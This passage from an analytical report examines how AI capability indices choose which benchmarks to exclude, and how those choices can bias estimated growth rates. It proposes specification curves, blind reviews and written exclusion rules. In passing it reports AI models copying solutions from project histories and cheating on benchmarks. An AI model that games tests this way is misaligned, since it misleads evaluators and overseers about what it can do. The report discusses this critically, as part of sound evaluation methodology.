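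| SWE-bench Verified and MATH Level 5 | Models reproduced solutions to the first, and the second may overlap with training data | Down, if recent models gained more than older ones |
| GSM8K and MMLU | Old public tests with reported leakage or errors | Unclear, because they help to place the models from before the break |

SWE-bench Verified appears in two sets because it has both faults, so the analyst should also remove each benchmark separately. For Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, the analyst could instead use only scores from the corrected versions. Comparing the results with those from removing the benchmarks entirely would show whether the corrections were enough.

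Each version should cover the same models. Dropping GPT-4 or a record from 2022 because it has fewer than four scores would change the earlier growth rate for reasons unrelated to the fault. The simplest solution is to exclude any model that falls below four scores in one version from all versions, including the original. If that excludes GPT-4, the data cannot support an estimate of the ratio with the suspect benchmarks removed, which is worth reporting.

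Removing a benchmark can change both the scores of the record-setting models and which models hold records. The analyst can separate these effects by fitting the trend once with the original record-holders and once with the new ones. Fixing the break at April 2024 in one run and estimating it in another would show whether the removal changes the size of the acceleration or only its date. The outcome in every case should be the ratio of the slopes, because the two anchor models hold growth between June 2024 and August 2025 constant in index points.

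The published range for the ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, so a fall from 1.85 to 1.5 would look like noise if the analyst compared separate intervals for the two fits. A paired comparison is more sensitive because much of the noise common to both fits cancels out. The analyst draws a random sample of models, fits the index to it with and without the suspect benchmarks, and records the change in the ratio. Repeating this a few thousand times gives an interval for the change itself.

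The last step is to remove many random sets of benchmarks, each matched to a suspect set in size, age and subject, because removing any benchmarks will change the ratio somewhat. If removing SWE-bench Verified and MATH Level 5 changes the ratio no more than removing a typical pair of software and maths tests of similar age, the faults in those two benchmarks explain little of the change. If the change is larger than in, say, 95% of the random draws, the estimated acceleration depends on benchmarks that there is separate reason to distrust.

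In Zhu's price index, a similar removal changed the estimated trend far more than the ranking, so a stable ranking of models would not show that the estimated growth rate is also stable.

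## How can exclusions be kept from being chosen to suit the result?

Index builders can reduce the risk of choosing exclusions to suit the result by writing down their exclusion rule before they see its effect, and by publishing the results of the other choices they could reasonably have made. The risk exists even when no one is cheating, because an analyst who already knows the trend can make a series of sensible decisions and still arrive at the growth rate they expected.

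### How honest choices add up

Nine benchmarks on Epoch AI's September 2026 list have a documented weakness: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the two old parts of FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, GSM8K, MMLU, GPQA Diamond and EBR-bench. An analyst who can keep or drop each one has 2⁹, or 512, possible indices. If half weight is also an option, the number rises to 3⁹, or 19,683.

Most of these indices would probably differ little, but small effects add up when the exclusions all shift the result in the same direction. Suppose the frontier grows by 15 points a year with all nine benchmarks included. Five of them each raise that rate by 0.3 points, and the other four each lower it by 0.3. An analyst who suspects that leaks exaggerate progress will look hardest at the five, drop them and get 13.5 points a year. Another analyst, who suspects that bad answer keys hide progress, will drop the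 four and get 16.2. Both can cite a real fault in every benchmark they removed.

In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that the choice of analysis can depend on the data even when a researcher runs only one analysis, because different data would have led the same researcher to a different one. For example, an index builder might see the top score jump after a release, check for leaks, find one and remove the benchmark. If the score had not jumped, nobody would have checked. The removal is justified, but over several years this habit removes more benchmarks that exaggerate progress than benchmarks that understate it.

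Gelman and Loken favour repeating a study on fresh data with the analysis fixed in advance, where that is possible. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl did this with a finding of their own. In a sample of 1,979 people, political moderates seemed to perceive shades of grey more accurately than extremists, but the effect vanished when they repeated the study with 1,300 new participants. An index builder cannot collect fresh data for past years, but can fix the exclusions now and apply them to next year's models. For past exclusions, the builder can at least state in writing whether they would have removed the benchmark if doing so had moved the growth rate the other way.

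### When builders look for faults

OpenAI began its February 2026 report on SWE-bench Verified by noting that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the models or the tasks were responsible. The question was sensible, and the audit found real faults. But an index builder who audits only the benchmarks whose scores have stalled will tend to remove the ones that slow the index's rise.

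The choice of replacement can matter even more. The best score on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, rose by about 86 points a year, compared with 12 on SWE-bench Verified. At these rates, the switch would make a weighted average rise about 7 points a year faster if the benchmark counts for 10% of it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced the same switch for its dashboard in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, because models were approaching the ceiling of earlier tests.

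OpenAI retracted its recommendation within five months. This counts in the company's favour, because it had audited a benchmark on which scores were rising quickly and the best models looked good. It also shows the risk of replacing a benchmark with one that nobody has audited to the same standard.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified later began rising again. On 1 September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%. Vals AI uses its own set-up, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the 80.9% that OpenAI cited. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 485, including at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged faulty. Leakage or an overcount of faults could explain this. Either way, someone who dropped the benchmark in February because it was holding the index back may have removed a source of later growth.

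A well-founded exclusion can also reorder a ranking. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index, a separate ranking of programming tools, after catching models copying solutions. It replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77.

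Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. These figures are consistent with a plain average of three tests, in which replacing a score of 31 with one of 64 adds 11 points. Artificial Analysis had a good reason, unrelated to Codex's rank, for replacing SWE-bench Pro. But a reader who sees only the new ranking cannot tell how much of Codex's rise comes from the new test.

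### Looking only at the failures

Auditors who check only failed tasks, as OpenAI did on SWE-bench Verified, find errors that lower scores and miss those that raise them. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and auditors conclude that faulty tests caused 40 of the 100 failures. They raise its score from 80% to 88%. If 40 of the 400 passes were undeserved, the correct score would still be 80%.

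The unexamined errors also affect the trend. At the same 10% rate, an older model that passed 200 tasks would have 20 undeserved passes, adding 4 percentage points to its score, while the newer model would have 40, adding 8. The newer model's lead would look 4 points larger than it was.

METR had maintainers review AI-written repairs that the automatic grader had accepted. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers. They also reviewed 31 repairs that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid repair.

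METR's results make the grader look too lenient, while OpenAI's make it look too strict. Both can be right, because OpenAI studied the tasks that a strong model failed most often, and METR studied mostly repairs that had passed. Neither sample can show whether the benchmark's overall score is too high or too low, or by how much.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro was broader, since its filter also looked for tests that incomplete repairs could pass. But engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks the filter had flagged, leaving 445 without human review. None of the 286 had "not broken" as the engineers' most common verdict. The filter may have been very accurate, or engineers who knew that a task had been flagged may have expected to find something wrong with it. Including a few dozen unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

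### Ties between index builders and developers

The organisations that decide on exclusions often have links to the companies whose models they rank. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and members of DeepMind's AGI safety team helped write it. Epoch AI discloses this, publishes the code, and describes the index as an independent product to which it has full rights.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, has invested in Artificial Analysis, as DeepLearning.AI disclosed in its article on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. An investor in an index company does not necessarily favour any one developer, but may benefit from the attention the index gets when a new version has a new leader.

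Early access also makes testers dependent on developers. Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, as METR did, according to the profile of Epoch AI on Hugo Bowne's website. Testers need this access to publish timely results, and a developer can withhold it next time. A tester could therefore lose access by deciding that the benchmark on which a developer's model scores best had leaked.

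OpenAI audited benchmarks on which its own models compete. METR notes that Anthropic's models had the best results on SWE-bench Verified for most of the benchmark's history, so a suspicious reader could see a commercial advantage in withdrawing it. But OpenAI's explanation is at least as plausible. It reported that it first noticed signs of leakage in its own models, and it has a reason to want accurate tests because it uses coding benchmarks when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

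None of these ties is evidence that anyone chose an exclusion to please a developer, but they give readers a reason to want safeguards that work whatever the builder's motive. Disclosing a tie does not show whether it affected a decision. Epoch AI's safeguards against selective reporting by developers do not protect the index from a biased choice of which benchmarks to keep.

### Publishing every defensible answer

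An analyst can calculate the result under every reasonable set of choices instead of picking one. Sara Steegen and colleagues did this in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), which reanalyzed a published study of whether women's religious and political attitudes vary with the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had made many small decisions, such as which days to count as fertile and which participants to exclude. Steegen and colleagues built every data set that reasonable decisions could have produced, 120 for one experiment and 210 for the other, and showed that the findings depended heavily on which data set they used.

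In *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson include a version of an analysis only if it is a sensible way to answer the question, statistically valid, and not redundant with another version. The analyst then sorts the results by size, marks which decisions produced each one, and tests whether the whole set could have arisen if there were no real effect.

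METR's appendix already contains a small set of results of this kind. To test whether SWE-bench Verified overstates progress, METR compared the automatic grader's pass rates with the maintainers' decisions on the same models' work. The standard errors in the last column show the typical size of chance variation.

| METR's choice | Grader's lead over maintainers (points) | Growth in that lead (points a year) | Standard error of the growth |
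|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, adjusted for reviewers' inconsistency | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| No adjustment | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| No adjustment, and a repair counts if it is at least 80% finished | 23.8 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Only the scikit-learn project | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Only the Sphinx project | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The grader is more generous than the maintainers in every row, so that conclusion is robust. Its lead over them grows in five rows, but the growth is statistically significant at the 5% level in only three of those, and the lead shrinks in the scikit-learn row. METR therefore calls its result on growth weak evidence. If METR had published only the Sphinx figure, its claim about growth would have looked much stronger.

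### A specification curve for the frontier growth rate

Anyone can apply the same method to the ECI using the scores that Epoch AI publishes. The conclusion to test is that the frontier has risen faster since 2024 than before. To keep the calculation easy to check, growth here is the rise in the best score divided by the time it took, without a fitted line. Four decisions are open to reasonable disagreement:

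- The earlier period can start in December 2021, as in Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration, when the best score was about 104. It can also start with GPT-4 in March 2023, because the index normally excludes models from before that year.
- The break can fall in April 2024, the date that fits the data best, or in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. In the second case, the jump from 130.0 to o1-mini's 136.6 can count as new growth, or the later period can start after it, as it does in Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year.
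- The later period can end in December 2025, like Epoch AI's original analysis, or in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5.
- The final score can stand as published, or the analyst can subtract 2.9 points for inflated benchmarks. This is the inflation that Ho and colleagues estimated, converted to ECI points.

Together these make 24 combinations (2 × 3 × 2 × 2). A record that starts with LLaMA-65B fails the admission test because that model did not set a real record. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a period ending in December 2025, and the second is for one ending in June 2026. The ratios compare growth after the break with growth before it.

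| Break, and treatment of the final score | Points a year after the break | Ratio if the record starts in December 2021 | Ratio if it starts in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, as published | 16.4 / 16.1 | 1.62 / 1.59 | 12.4 / 12.2 |
| April 2024, less 2.9 points | 14.7 / 14.8 | 1.45 / 1.46 | 11.1 / 11.2 |
| September 2024 with the jump, as published | 20.1 / 18.7 | 2.14 / 1.98 | 7.9 / 7.4 |
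| September 2024 with the jump, less 2.9 points | 17.8 / 17.0 | 1.89 / 1.81 | 7.0 / 6.7 |
| September 2024 after the jump, as published | 14.8 / 14.9 | 1.57 / 1.58 | 5.8 / 5.9 |
| September 2024 after the jump, less 2.9 points | 12.5 / 13.2 | 1.32 / 1.40 | 4.9 / 5.2 |

Growth is faster after the break in all 24 combinations. It is at least 1.5 times as fast as before in 20 of them (83%) and at least 1.85 times as fast, Epoch AI's published estimate, in 15 (63%). The growth rate since the break ranges from 12.5 to 20.1 points a year, with a median of 15.5.

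The ratios run from 1.3 to 12.4, but the highest ones mean little because they come from dividing by the very small gain between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola showed in a 2005 paper how to find which decision matters most. They treated each choice made in constructing the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index as a random input and calculated how much of the variation in the results it caused. In the 24 combinations above, the start date accounts for about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio. The break accounts for about 4%, the end date and the allowance for inflated benchmarks each account for less than 1%, and interactions between the choices account for the rest.

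The allowance matters more for the growth rate itself, which it lowers by 1.3 to 2.3 points a year, but it does not remove the acceleration. Even in the combination with the lowest ratio, removing the acceleration would require inflation since the break to reach 6.7 points, more than twice the estimate.

These percentages are not probabilities, because the combinations share most of their data and adding a third start date would change every percentage. Subtracting a fixed allowance also only approximates refitting the index without the suspect benchmarks. The full version would refit the index for all 512 subsets at each of three minimum numbers of scores per model. That would take 1,536 fits, or about two hours if each fit of the older least-squares method takes five seconds.

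The analyst would also have to run the same combinations on simulated histories in which progress never sped up, to check whether noise could produce the whole curve. The spread should include repeated runs of the same method, since publishing only one is also a choice. In *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, four of ten runs settled on a second solution that moved the projected dates for matching human experts by a few months to several years.

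### Epoch AI's plan for user-chosen subsets

Readers could test exclusions themselves if the builder let them recalculate the index. In 2025, Epoch AI described a plan to let users choose subsets of benchmarks, which would have allowed this and also helped readers who want to give more weight to a particular skill, such as coding.

By late November 2026, Epoch AI had introduced separate scores for software engineering, maths and cybersecurity, which its *Domain-specific ECI* describes. Epoch AI decides which benchmarks belong to each score. It apparently offers no tool for choosing others, as its documentation does not mention one.

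The domain scores cannot replace the missing tool. For software and maths, Epoch AI takes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. A leaked benchmark outside a domain can therefore still affect that domain's scores, because it helped set the difficulties of the domain's benchmarks. Epoch AI also scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, and warns against using the results to compare long-term trends.

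A reader who can program could still use the public code to refit the index on any subset of the benchmarks. Most subsets would probably produce similar model rankings. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks had correlations with the ECI ranging from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. But growth rates could differ, because two benchmarks can be perfectly correlated even if scores rise twice as fast on one as on the other.

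A web page with a tick box for each benchmark would let more people run these checks, but it would also make it easier to search for a preferred answer. To discourage this, the page could show each result next to the range across all subsets, so that anyone quoting an extreme value would see how extreme it was.

### A protocol, and the objections to it

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a standard guide published by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre in 2008, tells index builders to define what an index measures and set criteria for choosing its components before they select any data. It also warns that people can misuse an index to support a policy they already favour if its construction is not transparent. For AI indices, the equivalent of those criteria is an exclusion rule written before anyone sees the scores it will affect.

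| Fault | Evidence that triggers the rule | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The five best models all score above 90%, after correction for label flaws | No influence on frontier scores from the next version, but the benchmark can still link older models |
| Label flaws | Auditors find that more than 5% of a random sample of results are misgraded | Repair and rescore, and rescale in the meantime if the error rate is known |
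| Leakage | Scores on public questions exceed scores on matched secret ones by more than 5 points | Exclude results from models that could have trained on the questions |

The main purpose of a threshold is to keep the builder from choosing exclusions after seeing the result, and a threshold set in advance can do that even if the number is arbitrary. For example, when Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025, the best scores that DeepLearning.AI reported were 90.1% and 96.9%. A 95% limit on the top score would have removed only AIME 2025. The builder can also publish results for slightly higher and lower limits.

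A rule written in advance cannot cover every fault. One written in 2025, for example, might not have covered models that copy solutions from a project's history. The builder should still be able to exclude a benchmark in such cases, but should label the exclusion as made outside the rule and publish the index with and without the benchmark for at least a year. If a benchmark's scores are already public, the builder could have tailored the rule to them. The builder can still date the rule and treat only the results for later models as a fair test of it.

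#### Reviewers who don't know what is at stake

The people who judge whether a question is faulty should not know which models failed it or how removing it would change the ranking. METR did not tell the project maintainers whether a person or an AI model had written each repair. It also mixed in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, which showed how much of their disagreement with the grader was ordinary inconsistency. OpenAI's engineers judged each SWE-bench Pro task before they saw the automated analysis, although they knew someone had flagged the task.

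Blind reviewers may miss faults that a model's failed attempts would reveal, as happened in the 2024 review of SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers could therefore first record a verdict from the task alone, then revise it after reading attempts with the models' names removed. The builder would publish both verdicts.

The person who decides on the exclusion should also be blind to the result, which is difficult when the same small team runs the tests and fits the index. Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter described a solution from physics in a 2015 article in *Nature*. Software adds a hidden random number to the result, and the researchers remove it only after they have finalized their analysis. An index builder could hide the growth rate this way, though imperfectly, since an experienced analyst can often guess whether dropping a benchmark will raise or lower the trend.

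#### Audits on a calendar

Auditors should examine a random sample of passes as well as failures, on a schedule that does not depend on whether scores have stalled. In the earlier example of a model with 400 passes, checking 100 of them at random would estimate how much undeserved passes raise its score with a typical error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect an 8-point inflation.

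The obvious objection to auditing every benchmark is the labour involved. OpenAI's two audits needed at least 2,258 human reviews, with six or more for each of 138 tasks and five for each of 286. Checking 200 items in each of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, with three reviewers per item, would take 35,400 reviews. Epoch AI's new Benchmark Reviews may cover some of this work, but the organisation would probably have to start with the benchmarks that most affect the leading models' scores. It could choose among the rest by lottery, so that nobody's suspicions determine the order.

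#### Two series side by side

When a builder changes the set of benchmarks, it should publish the old and new indices together for a while, for the same models, so that readers can see how much of a change in rank or growth comes from the new set. Builders differ on whether to keep running retired benchmarks on new models. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench, while Vals AI keeps its old SWE-bench Verified results online but has stopped running the benchmark because it is saturated.

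Running retired tests costs money, and publishing two indices lets developers advertise whichever one scores them higher. A short overlap between the old and new versions would limit both problems. The builder could run both on about ten models, including several from before the change, and announce in advance which version is official. If a model has cheated on the old benchmark, the builder can mark that score and still publish the series.

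#### Conditions for return

A builder who removes a benchmark should also state the conditions for restoring it. A benchmark with flawed labels could return once independent reviewers had found an acceptable error rate in a random sample of the corrected version and the builder had rescored the older models. A leaked benchmark could return with new, secret questions, or with its old questions for models that had finished training before the leak. Without such conditions, exclusions would accumulate, and if the builder had looked harder for faults in benchmarks that favored one result, the exclusions would increasingly bias the index against that result.

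The objection to letting removed benchmarks return is that developers would lobby for the ones on which they do well. The best protection is to require the same kind of evidence for returning a benchmark as for removing it, and to record both decisions in a dated log. Epoch AI already keeps such a log for SWE-bench Verified, with version numbers and a note on whether each change to its software should affect scores. The log does not yet have an entry for the "Flawed" rating.
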